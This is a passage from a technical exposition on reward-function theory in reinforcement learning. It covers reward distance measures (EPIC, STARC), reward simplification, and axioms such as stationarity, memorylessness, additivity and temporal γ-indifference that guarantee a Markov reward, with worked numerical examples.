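S and S' have the same distribution, so these changes add up to 0. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. Positive multipliers and added constants don't change the correlation, so equivalent reward functions have distance 0.

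Gleave and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP, an agent that follows the best policy for R_B loses at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

of expected return under R_A. The number K is large if the chosen distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies use. EPIC does not depend on the transition probabilities, so one distance can support a bound for many environments. They also suggest using the distance to group reward models when nobody knows the true reward, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be correct. That inference is weaker if the models learned from the same flawed data.

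EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics. It pairs states at random, so it evaluates reward functions on transitions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues against this because a learned reward function is often inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, and proposes a distance that takes the transition probabilities into account. EPIC also doesn't remove differences due to S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate report that, for any reward function, redistribution alone can produce two others whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1, although all three order policies identically.

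The procedure described earlier that also removes redistribution for a given environment is called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). In the problem with Quit, its first step gave the list 0, −0.5, −2.5 when the reward for leaving b was 10, and 0, −23, −25 when it was 100. Dividing each list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, gives 0, −0.20, −0.98 and 0, −0.68, −0.74. Half the distance between these lists is 0.27. Dividing instead by the best-to-worst range, another permitted measure of size, gives 0, −0.2, −1 and 0, −0.92, −1, which are the negatives of the regrets in the table.

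Skalse and Abate explain that, in the version of STARC they use, the largest distance, 1, means that two reward functions order policies in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 does not indicate partial agreement. Distances from different versions of STARC agree up to constant factors.

A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the best-to-worst range. Skalse and Abate define this regret over all pairs of policies, whereas EPIC's bound covers only optimal ones. In the problem with Quit, Risky stays optimal when the reward for leaving b is raised from 10 to 100, so a fully trained agent loses nothing. But under the altered rewards, taking Risky 8% of the time and Quit otherwise is as good as Safe. An agent that is still learning could therefore switch from Safe to this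 mixture, and its value under the original rewards would fall from 2 to 0.2, a loss of 1.8, or 72% of the range.

A STARC distance applies only to the environment used to compute it. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions on a grid where the agent slips. Both amount to giving a reward of 1 for a move right and −1 for a move left. If the agent stops slipping, one still rewards moves to the right, but the other rewards moves to the left.

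### Simplifying a reward function before reading it

Someone inspecting a learned reward function can first look for an equivalent one that is easier to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the potential whose shaped reward minimizes a chosen objective. One objective is the average absolute reward, which favours functions with many zeros. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones.

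In the running example, the first cost gives Φ(s₀) = 2, Φ(a) = 4, Φ(b) = 10 and Φ(c) = 0. The reward is then 0 for entering a, 3 for entering b, −2 for entering c, and 0 for leaving any of them. The absolute values of the rewards add up to 5 instead of 14, and a reader can see at once that b is 3 better than a and c is 2 worse than a.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where only the goal square had a reward. Shaping hid this pattern, even when the potential was random, but their method recovered something close to the original. Reward functions learned from simulated preference comparisons remained noisy after simplification. Since no shaping they found could remove the noise, it probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards. The simplified function may still not predict how an agent will behave after training. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn,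 and an imperfect algorithm may reach different policies from two equivalent reward functions.

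## Axioms that split a utility into rewards for single steps

Scaling and shaping turn one reward function into another, so they are relevant only if some reward function fits the agent's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee that one does. They give every whole trajectory a utility, but don't constrain how the utilities of two trajectories relate when the trajectories share most of their steps.

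Suppose a hiker reaches a mountain hut by a hard trail or an easy one, and then eats a hot or a cold meal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any utilities for the four combinations. For example, the hiker might prefer a hot meal after the hard trail and a cold one after the easy trail. A reward that depends only on the meal can't represent these preferences, because it ranks the two meals the same way after either trail.

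Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward that depends on the whole history always exists. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history followed by the transition t, the reward for t can be the utility it adds:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the right total, but each one may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward requires a further axiom about how preferences between futures may depend on the past.

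### Koopmans's stationarity

Economists met this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, wanted to know why people might prefer to have good things sooner. He started from postulates about how someone compares unending programs of consumption, x = (x₁, x₂, …), with no element of chance. If αx is the program that begins with α and continues with x one period later, his stationarity postulate amounts to

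αx ≽ αy exactly when x ≽ y.

A shared first period therefore doesn't change which option someone prefers, and neither does delaying both options equally. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. By stationarity, this person also prefers one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

Koopmans's original analysis had technical gaps. For example, he applied his postulates to every conceivable program, which has the unintended consequence that utility must be bounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repair the theorem by restricting the set of programs. Besides stationarity, they require that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on later consumption. With some conditions on continuity and the remote future, these axioms hold exactly when the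 person ranks programs by

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The discount factor ρ is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended stationarity to lotteries over programs. He also assumed that consumption in the first period doesn't affect preferences between lotteries over later periods. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of consuming c and then following program y is then

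U(c,y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), with B(c) between 0 and 1.

The discount B(c) can vary with the amount consumed, so a person may be more impatient in rich periods than in poor ones. To get a constant discount, Epstein also had to assume that preferences between lotteries over the first two periods don't depend on what comes later. B is unique. Replacing U with bU + a, where b is positive, changes v to bv + a(1 − B), and v can't change in any other way.

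### Pitis's prospects

In Epstein's model, any level of consumption can follow any other, and the person makes no choices along the way. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) adapted the approach to agents that act in an environment with states. Preferences are over prospects. A prospect (s,Π) is the random course of events that results when the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π, which may depend on the history.

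Pitis avoids preferences between trajectories because it is unclear what they should reflect. If an agent walked along the edge of a cliff and didn't fall, someone could judge the trajectory by the risk or by the outcome. Preferences between policies alone are no better, since one policy may be preferable to another in some states but worse in others.

A prospect doesn't mention the past, so Pitis has to assume that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier events. He calls this assumption Markov preference. He then applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over prospects and adds three more:

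- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between them there. What a policy would do in situations that never arise doesn't matter.
- Dynamic consistency: let T(s,a) be the lottery over next states when the agent takes action a in s, and let aΠ be the policy that takes a and then follows Π. Then (s,aΠ) ≻ (s,aΩ) exactly when (T(s,a),Π) ≻ (T(s,a),Ω). Taking the action doesn't change which plan the agent prefers for afterwards.
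- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and Ω from then on, the utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation:

U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s',Π)], with Γ(s,a) > 0.

The utility has the usual form, except that the discount Γ may depend on the state and action. A Markov decision process with a fixed discount below 1 satisfies all the axioms, but so do preferences that no fixed discount can represent.

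### The cliff example

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths (high, middle and low). The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

| Starting path | Stay there forever | Go down to the low path at once | Wait one step, then go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Middle | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Low | 100 | – | – |

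Waiting one step and staying forever begin with the same move, so the difference between their utilities is the discount γ times the difference one step later. This gives 60 − 50 = γ(70 − 50), or γ = 1/2, from the high path and 70 − 0 = γ(80 − 0), or γ = 7/8, from the middle path, so no fixed γ fits both. Potential shaping doesn't help, because it shifts the utilities of all prospects from a given state by the same amount, which leaves the differences in each equation unchanged.

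The numbers fit if each move has its own discount. Staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, which gives 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 if the agent stays forever. Staying on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Pitis doesn't explain why someone might have these preferences, but he claims that nothing about them looks irrational and that a designer who rules them out should have a reason.

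An ordinary MDP can still reproduce the optimal policy and its value for any γ below 1. Pitis sets the reward for an action to its utility when followed by optimal play, minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. With γ = 0.9, the reward for staying on the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and for the middle path it is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying forever is therefore worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle one, although the true utilities are 50 and 0. An agent that never learns to go down would wrongly prefer the middle path.

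Γ can even be greater than 1. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, where it continues optimally for a utility of 80. If the reward for trying to stay is 25 and Γ is 1.2, the utility X of always trying satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2(½X + ½ × 80),

so X is 182.5. The sum of discounted rewards would be infinite if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is 0. Epstein's proof that the discount is below 1 doesn't apply here, because it relies on preferences over arbitrary sequences. Pitis thinks that such preferences are too much to ask for, since a chess player has no need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

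### Memorylessness

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh return to preferences over what actually happens. Their outcomes are fragments of trajectories, and they treat the empty fragment ε as the same outcome in every state. They add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

Memorylessness requires that a shared past doesn't change the ranking of futures. For every fragment τ that ends in a state s, and all lotteries L and M over fragments that start in s,

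τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

This is close to Koopmans's stationarity, but it covers lotteries and only compares futures that can follow the same state. The preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each transition such that the utility function with

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

represents it. The proof relies on the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem:

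1. The four original axioms provide a utility function u for fragments. Choose its zero so that u(ε) = 0. Its unit is still free.
2. Take a transition t that leads to s'. Each fragment τ that starts in s' now has two numbers, its own utility u(τ) and the utility u(t·τ) of the longer fragment.
3. The expected value of u(τ) ranks lotteries over futures from s'. The expected value of u(t·τ) ranks the same lotteries when t comes first. By memorylessness, the two rankings are identical.
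4. Two utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries differ by a positive affine transformation. There are therefore constants r(t) and m(t), with m(t) > 0, such that u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) for every τ.

Conversely, any such utility satisfies memorylessness. Adding a transition at the start multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which doesn't change their ranking. Repeating this argument covers a past of any length.

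Setting τ = ε in the formula shows that r(t) is the utility of the single transition t. The multiplier m(t) is [u(t·τ) − u(t)]/u(τ) for any τ with nonzero utility. Rescaling u rescales every r(t) and leaves the multipliers unchanged, so r is unique up to a positive factor. The multipliers are unique except for a transition after which every possible future is as good as ε. Its multiplier has no effect and can be any positive number.

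The rewards no longer have a free zero for every state, because the empty fragment has a utility of 0 everywhere.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a model with these rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP. The utility of three transitions in a row is

r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃),

so the multipliers act as discounts that depend on what the agent has done. If every multiplier equals γ, this is the usual discounted return. Pitis's Γ plays the same role, but it can't depend on the next state, because his dynamic consistency compares plans before chance has settled where the agent ends up.

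An agent in an affine-reward MDP can choose well without remembering the past. The past multiplies the utility of every possible future by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the best action in a state doesn't depend on the history that led there. If every policy has an expected utility when the agent acts forever, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

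### When the same meal is worth more after a hard trail

Suppose the hiker always prefers a hot meal to a cold one and a cold meal to none, but cares twice as much about food after the hard trail as after the easy one. A hot meal on its own has a utility of 3, and a cold meal on its own has a utility of 1. The easy trail has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and the hard trail has a reward of −2 and a multiplier of 2.

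| | Hot meal | Cold meal | No meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the easy trail | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After the hard trail | 4 | 0 | −2 |

Memorylessness holds because, in both rows, the utility of a cold meal is a third of the way from that of no meal to that of a hot one, so the hiker ranks all lotteries over meals the same way after either trail.

But no reward function whose rewards add up can represent these preferences. If the hut serves hot food, the hiker prefers the hard trail by 4 to 3. If it serves only cold food, the hiker prefers the easy trail by 1 to 0. When rewards add up, the difference in value between the two trails is the same whatever the meal is. A fixed discount doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the value of the meal equally on both trails.

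### Additivity

To get an ordinary sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two fragments that end in s, let L and M be lotteries that start in s, and let N and K be any lotteries. For every probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

In other words, if one branch of each gamble begins with the same past, replacing that past in both gambles doesn't change which gamble is better, even when the other branches differ. If N and K are the same, the independence axiom lets us drop them, and taking τ₂ to be empty then gives memorylessness. This axiom is stronger than memorylessness because N and K can differ, in which case the comparison depends on how much better L is than M.

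Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They mention a simpler condition that achieves the same result in combination with memorylessness. If τ₁ and τ₂ both end where τ₃ and τ₄ begin, then

½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ~ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃).

The hiker violates this condition. Suppose a fair coin decides between the trails, and a hot meal is available after only one of them. The expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 if the meal is available after the hard trail, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 if it is available after the easy trail. The condition requires these to be equal.

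It also forces every multiplier to be 1. Let τ₁ be a transition t, let τ₂ and τ₄ be empty, and let τ₃ be a fragment τ whose utility isn't 0. The condition becomes

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

In utilities, this is r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. Where the multiplier has no effect, it can be set to 1 as well. The preference therefore satisfies the four original axioms and additivity if and only if some reward function gives

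u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

This r is unique up to a positive factor. Under additivity, preferences between lotteries from one initial state determine all preferences over fragments that the agent can reach from there, because the utility of a later fragment is the utility of the whole route minus the utility of the part before the fragment.

Additivity excludes even ordinary discounting. In the Safe and Risky problem, every multiplier is 1/2, so the preferences satisfy memorylessness but not additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest representing a discount as a chance that the process ends. If the process stops after each step with probability 1/2, the agent receives the reward of 10 for leaving b only half the time, so its expected value is still 5. The discount is then part of the environment rather than the preference. Bowling and colleagues' axiom of temporal γ-indifference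 relaxes additivity so that the preference itself can include a discount.

### Path-obliviousness

In chess or tennis, the result is usually all that matters, whereas a gymnast's score depends on the whole performance. For goals of the first kind, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an axiom stronger than additivity, path-obliviousness. Let L and M start in s, and let L' and M' start in another state or the same one. If L' leads to each final state with the same probability as L, and M' with the same probability as M, then

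pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)K exactly when pL' + (1 − p)N ≽ pM' + (1 − p)K.

One consequence is that any two routes between the same two states are equally good. Suppose the agent can reach every state from some state s₀. The preference then satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and path-obliviousness if and only if there is a function φ on states such that every fragment τ has the utility

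u(τ) = φ(end of τ) − φ(start of τ).

We can construct φ by choosing any value for φ(s₀) and adding the utility of a route from s₀ to s to get φ(s). Any route will do, because all routes from s₀ to s have the same utility. We can choose both the starting value and the unit, so φ is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The reward for a single transition is φ(s') − φ(s), which equals a potential-shaping term with γ = 1. Unlike a shaping potential, φ can differ between final states, and these differences fully determine the goal. The total reward around a loop is zero, so a penalty for each step violates path-obliviousness unless the state includes a clock.

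### Rationality or convenience

None of these axioms is as plausible a requirement of rationality as, say, transitivity. The philosopher Schwarz argues against stationarity in *Time consistency and stationarity* with the example of someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will have a glass in nine days. They may reasonably want wine today but not in ten days, which stationarity forbids.

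The wine drinker's preference is time-consistent, because their present and future selves agree that wine on the tenth day would be a bad idea. Yoram Halevy proved that time consistency implies stationarity if preferences also stay the same relative to the present. Under this assumption, someone who now prefers X in n days to Y in m days will again prefer X in n days to Y in m days when k days have passed. By time consistency, they already prefer X in n + k days to Y in m + k days. Schwarz objects to the added assumption because what the person wants "today" depends on what they drank yesterday.

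People also violate stationarity in practice. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, and economists developed alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting in response to observed violations. Pitis doesn't regard such evidence as decisive, because people often behave irrationally. But the wine drinker isn't making a mistake, so this defence doesn't apply to that example.

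Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But a fact can be irrelevant to prediction and still affect preferences. Whether someone has already seen a film does not change what the cinema will show, but it may well change which film they want to see. A designer can add such facts to the state, so memorylessness is partly a requirement on how the designer describes the world. Pitis acknowledges this in his reasons for Markov preference, which include that many learning agents can respond only to the current state and that one can always construct suitable states by separating histories that lead to different preferences.

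Dynamic consistency is easier to defend as a principle of rationality, because an agent that violates it makes plans it will later want to abandon. But dynamic consistency allows the discount to vary from action to action, so it doesn't justify the standard model, which has a fixed discount.

Additivity is a much stronger requirement. Suppose a coin flip gives someone either two good years or two bad ones. In a second gamble, they get one good year and one bad year, and the coin decides which comes first. Under any sum of yearly rewards, with or without a fixed discount, the two gambles are equally good. As Epstein notes, additive utility implies indifference to whether outcomes in different periods are correlated. Someone who wants to avoid two bad years in a row isn't obviously irrational, and an affine-reward MDP can represent this preference. For instance, it can use an exponential utility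 of total reward, with smaller multipliers after better years. According to Becker and Boyd, additive utility dominated research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while its economic plausibility was "pushed aside".

Modellers must also decide how widely to apply the original axioms. Pitis applies independence to every lottery over prospects, including prospects in which the agent itself acts at random. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also uses state-policy pairs and a discount that depends on the state and action, but applies independence only to randomness from outside the agent. An agent may then value randomness in its own choices, as an agent with an entropy bonus does, without violating the axiom.

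## The Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues

Additivity rules out discounting, while memorylessness allows multipliers of any positive size, including ones that make later rewards count for more. Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom between the two, temporal γ-indifference, which gives every transition its own discount between 0 and 1. Sutton's sentence has to be made precise before it can be proved, so they also state their interpretation of it as explicit assumptions. In the slides for their talk, they claim to settle the hypothesis by specifying what it requires of a goal, so their answer is a list of conditions rather than a yes or no.

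### From a slogan to a claim

The agent in their model receives an observation o and then chooses an action a. The pair t = (o,a) is a transition, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. The empty history is ε, and t·h is the history h with t placed before it. The model has no states. The next observation and the agent's choice of action may both depend on everything that has happened so far, so the results also cover environments that aren't Markov decision processes.

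Four assumptions turn the hypothesis into a mathematical claim:

1. A goal is a preference over lotteries over finite histories.
2. Let D_n(π) be the lottery over histories of length n that policy π produces in the environment. Then π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if there is some length N such that D_n(π₁) ≽ D_n(π₂) for every n from N onward.
3. Maximising cumulative reward means comparing policies by the same rule, but with the expected discounted sum of the first n rewards, V_n(π) = E[r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …], where every γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.
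4. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal has an r and a γ for which these two rankings of policies agree.

Under the rule in assumption 2, a policy can do worse for a long time and still be better. Suppose one policy spends 100 at the start on a machine that earns 2 per step, and another earns 1 per step without a machine. Their totals after n steps are 2n − 100 and n. The first policy is behind before step 100 and ahead after it, so it is the better policy.

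The rule doesn't rank every pair of policies. If one policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1 forever while another's stays at 0, there is no point after which either one stays ahead. Policies can therefore be incomparable even when the preference over lotteries is complete.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Comparing two utility differences is the same as comparing two fifty-fifty gambles, and uneven gambles can express multiples of a difference. Suppose A beats B by α times as much as C beats D:

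u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α gives

[u(A) + αu(D)]/(1 + α) = [u(B) + αu(C)]/(1 + α).

Each side is the expected utility of a gamble, so a preference can express the comparison without any numbers. Bowling and colleagues apply this to the effect of a transition t on two lotteries A and B. Let p = 1/(1 + γ(t)) be the probability of the branch that begins with t. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for all A, B and t,

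p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

In other words, t·A beats t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B.

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Let t be an hour's wait, A a concert and B a visit to the dentist. In the first gamble, heads means waiting and then going to the concert, and tails means going straight to the dentist. The second gamble swaps the concert and the dentist. Both give an even chance of each event and an even chance of having to wait. They differ only in which event comes after the wait, and the axiom requires indifference between them, however much better the concert is. Someone who thinks a wait spoils a concert but makes no difference to a dental appointment violates the axiom.

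If γ(t) is 1/2, the wait halves the gap between the concert and the dentist, so the branch with the wait must be twice as likely as the other. Suppose the concert has a utility of 10, the dentist −2 and the wait −1. The wait followed by the concert is worth −1 + ½ × 10 = 4, and the wait followed by the dentist is worth −1 − ½ × 2 = −2. The first gamble is worth ⅔ × 4 − ⅓ × 2 = 2, and the second is worth −⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10 = 2.

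### The theorem and its proof

The Markov reward theorem (Theorem 4.1) states that a preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a reward function r such that the utility with

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

represents it. This r is unique up to a positive factor.

The proof is short because the axiom already contains the discount:

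1. The four original axioms provide a utility function. Choose its zero so that u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the transition alone.
2. In the new axiom, let A be a history h and let B be ε. Multiplying both expected utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).
3. Since u(ε) is 0, this is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Conversely, if u has this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every h. The same holds for lotteries, so u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B), and rearranging gives the axiom.

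Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of length n gives the discounted sum of its n rewards, so the expected utility of D_n(π) is V_n(π). The two rankings of policies therefore agree in every environment, and the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the five axioms.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms do. The "only if" part is true of the whole preference over lotteries, but assumption 4 concerns only policies, and for ranking policies the axioms are sufficient but not all of them are necessary. For example, someone might rank histories of equal length by their total reward and refuse to compare histories of different lengths. This preference violates completeness, but the rule for policies compares only histories of equal length, so the same rewards, with γ(t) = 1, still rank every pair of policies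 correctly.

### Discounted, episodic and average reward

The form of the objective depends on γ(t), which comes from the preference. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, the objective is the usual discounted return.

A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because the discounts multiply and a single zero gives every later reward zero weight. In chess, for example, nothing after checkmate affects the utility of the game. But an agent that plays one game after another and cares about all of them needs a positive discount between games.

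If γ(t) is always 1, the totals may grow without limit, but the rule for comparing policies still works. Bowling and colleagues prove that if one policy has a higher average reward per step than another, its total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. In the machine example, the averages are 2 and 1. From some step onward, one policy's running average stays above the midpoint, 1.5, and the other's stays below it, so their totals never cross again.

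The rule can prefer one of two policies even when their average rewards are equal. Suppose both earn 1 per step, but one also receives a single bonus of 5. That policy stays 5 ahead forever after the bonus, so the rule prefers it. Bowling and colleagues prove that, when two policies have equal averages and their accumulated differences from the average, called biases, converge to different limits, the rule prefers the policy with the higher limit. The rule therefore distinguishes between policies that average reward ranks equally, so it doesn't fit someone who cares only about the long-run average.

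### Building the rewards from comparisons

Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that constructs r and γ by asking for comparisons:

1. List the empty history, every single transition t, and every transition repeated once, t·t.
2. Sort the list from worst to best.
3. For each item, search for the probability at which it is as good as a gamble between the best and the worst item. Repeatedly narrowing the range finds this probability to any chosen precision.
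4. Subtract the value of the empty history from all the others, so that u(ε) = 0.
5. Set r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

The last formula follows from u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). Sorting takes on the order of n log n comparisons, where n is twice the number of transitions.

In the Safe and Risky problem, the best item is leaving b twice, which is worth 10 + ½ × 10 = 15, and the worst items are worth 0. Leaving a once is as good as a 4/15 chance of the best item, leaving b once is as good as a 10/15 chance, and leaving a two times is as good as a 6/15 chance. So the rewards for leaving a and b are in the ratio 4 to 10, and γ for leaving a is (6/15)/(4/15) − 1 = 1/2.

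The formula for γ(t) divides by zero when r(t) is 0, as it is for four of the six transitions in the example (Safe, Risky, leaving c and staying in the absorbing state). We can then find γ(t) from another history. Leaving c and then b is worth 5, while leaving b at once is worth 10, so γ for leaving c is also 1/2.

The algorithm does not check the axioms. It uses only preferences about histories of at most two transitions and infers the rest, so it returns a reward function even for someone whose preferences about longer histories contradict that function. It also requires judgements about impossible events, such as leaving b twice.

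### Why only the unit is free

As under memorylessness, the preference determines the rewards up to a positive scale factor. It compares histories of different lengths, including the empty history, and these comparisons rule out potential-based shaping.

The table shows what happens in the Safe and Risky problem when Φ(a) = 2, which moves reward from leaving a to taking Safe.

| History | Utility with the original rewards | Utility after shaping |
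|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Leave a | 4 | 2 |
| Safe, then leave a | 2 | 2 |

The complete route has the same utility in both columns, but shaping changes the ranking of the histories. Before shaping, taking Safe and stopping was equally as good as doing nothing, and leaving a was better than taking Safe and then leaving a. After shaping, taking Safe and stopping is better than doing nothing, and the other two histories are equally good.

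A reward of zero now means that the transition is exactly as good as nothing happening, and a negative reward means that it is worse. The sign has this meaning because the designer has also judged whether each step, taken alone, is better than no step. When the only outcomes were complete trajectories from a given start, the sign gave no information about preferences, because shaping could reverse it.

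Designers may find that judgement hard to make. A chess player can rank complete games but may have no view on whether one pawn move followed by nothing is better than no move at all. A player who thinks it depends on what comes next lacks one of the preferences that the theorem requires.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) avoids these comparisons by considering only trajectories of one fixed length. A preference over lotteries then determines each trajectory's total reward up to a positive affine transformation, so the zero point is again arbitrary. The rewards may depend on the whole history, and the preference doesn't determine how a total is divided among the steps.

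### The freedom that returns with policies

The comparisons that fix the zero of the reward don't affect the choice of policy, because D_n(π₁) and D_n(π₂) always contain histories of the same length. With a fixed discount, adding c to every reward adds c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) to V_n for every policy. This changes the preference over histories but preserves the ranking of policies, including ties.

Within a single environment, the rewards can vary even more without changing the order of policies. In the Safe and Risky problem, for example, raising the reward for leaving b from 10 to 100 kept the order the same. That problem gives no reward after the second step, so V_n equals the expected return for all n ≥ 2, and the rule gives the usual policy order.

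In tasks that never end, two policies with equal returns may not tie under the rule of Bowling and colleagues. With γ = 1/2, a policy that receives a single reward of 1 at the start has a return of 1, and so does a policy that receives 1/2 at every step. But the second policy's discounted running total is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which never reaches 1, so the rule ranks the first policy strictly higher.

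Shaping can create such a difference. In a finite MDP with a fixed discount below 1, it changes the expected total of the first n rewards to

V_n(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] + γⁿE[Φ(sₙ)].

The middle term is the same for every policy, and the last term shrinks to 0. Shaping therefore can't change which of two policies is eventually ahead if their expected returns differ. If their returns are equal, the last term may determine which is ahead. Suppose the agent can go to x or to y, stays there forever, and never receives any reward. With γ = 1/2, Φ(x) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 1/2 on entering x and −1/2 at every later step. The discounted running total for x is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always above the 0 for y. Shaping has broken the tie in favor of x under the rule, although both infinite returns are still 0.

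When γ is 1, the last term doesn't shrink. It can't change which policy has the higher average reward, since Φ is bounded, but it can reverse the order of two policies with the same average. For example, if entering y gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, y is better than x, but setting Φ(x) = 5 raises the total for x to 5 and makes x better.

### Memorylessness, additivity and endings

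Bowling and colleagues relate their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to those in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition (Theorem 6.2). Memorylessness is equivalent to the same axiom where γ(t) can be any non-negative number, including values above 1 (Theorem 6.1).

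The hiker who cares twice as much about food after the hard trail satisfies memorylessness but violates temporal γ-indifference as Bowling and colleagues state it, because the hard trail has a multiplier of 2. Their proof of the Markov reward theorem would also work with that multiplier. The limit of 1 comes from assumption 3, where they decide what counts as a cumulative sum, and they give no argument that the hiker is irrational.

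Theorem 6.1 needs a correction when γ(t) = 0. The new axiom then becomes t·A ~ t·B for all A and B, as it should when t ends the episode. But memorylessness requires t·A ~ t·B to imply A ~ B, so an agent that isn't indifferent between all futures can't satisfy memorylessness for such a t. The proof assumes γ(t) is positive at this point, and the theorem is correct with that restriction.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates memorylessness to allow terminal events. Each event must either preserve the ranking of all lotteries over what follows or make them all equally good. Events of the second kind are terminal, and they are exactly the events whose multiplier is 0.

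Shakerinava and colleagues also state temporal γ-indifference with a single γ for all events. Under that version, a task with a positive discount can't contain a terminal event, so a modeller must represent the end of a game by an absorbing state with zero reward. If γ(t) can vary, the absorbing state is unnecessary, because the discount can be 0.9 during the game and 0 at the end.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

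The goals so far have been subjective in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, because they concern what the agent itself observes and does. In practice the goal is usually objective, which means that a designer has the goal and the agent pursues it.

A designer may see more than the agent does, as when the owner of a cleaning robot notices milk that the robot has spilled behind itself. The theorem still applies if the histories are sequences of the designer's observations, which can include the agent's actions. If the designer sees the true state of the environment and the agent sees only part of it, the rewards and discounts become functions of the true state and the action. The designer's observations may also include a record of the past, so a goal that depends on history for the agent need not depend on it for the designer.

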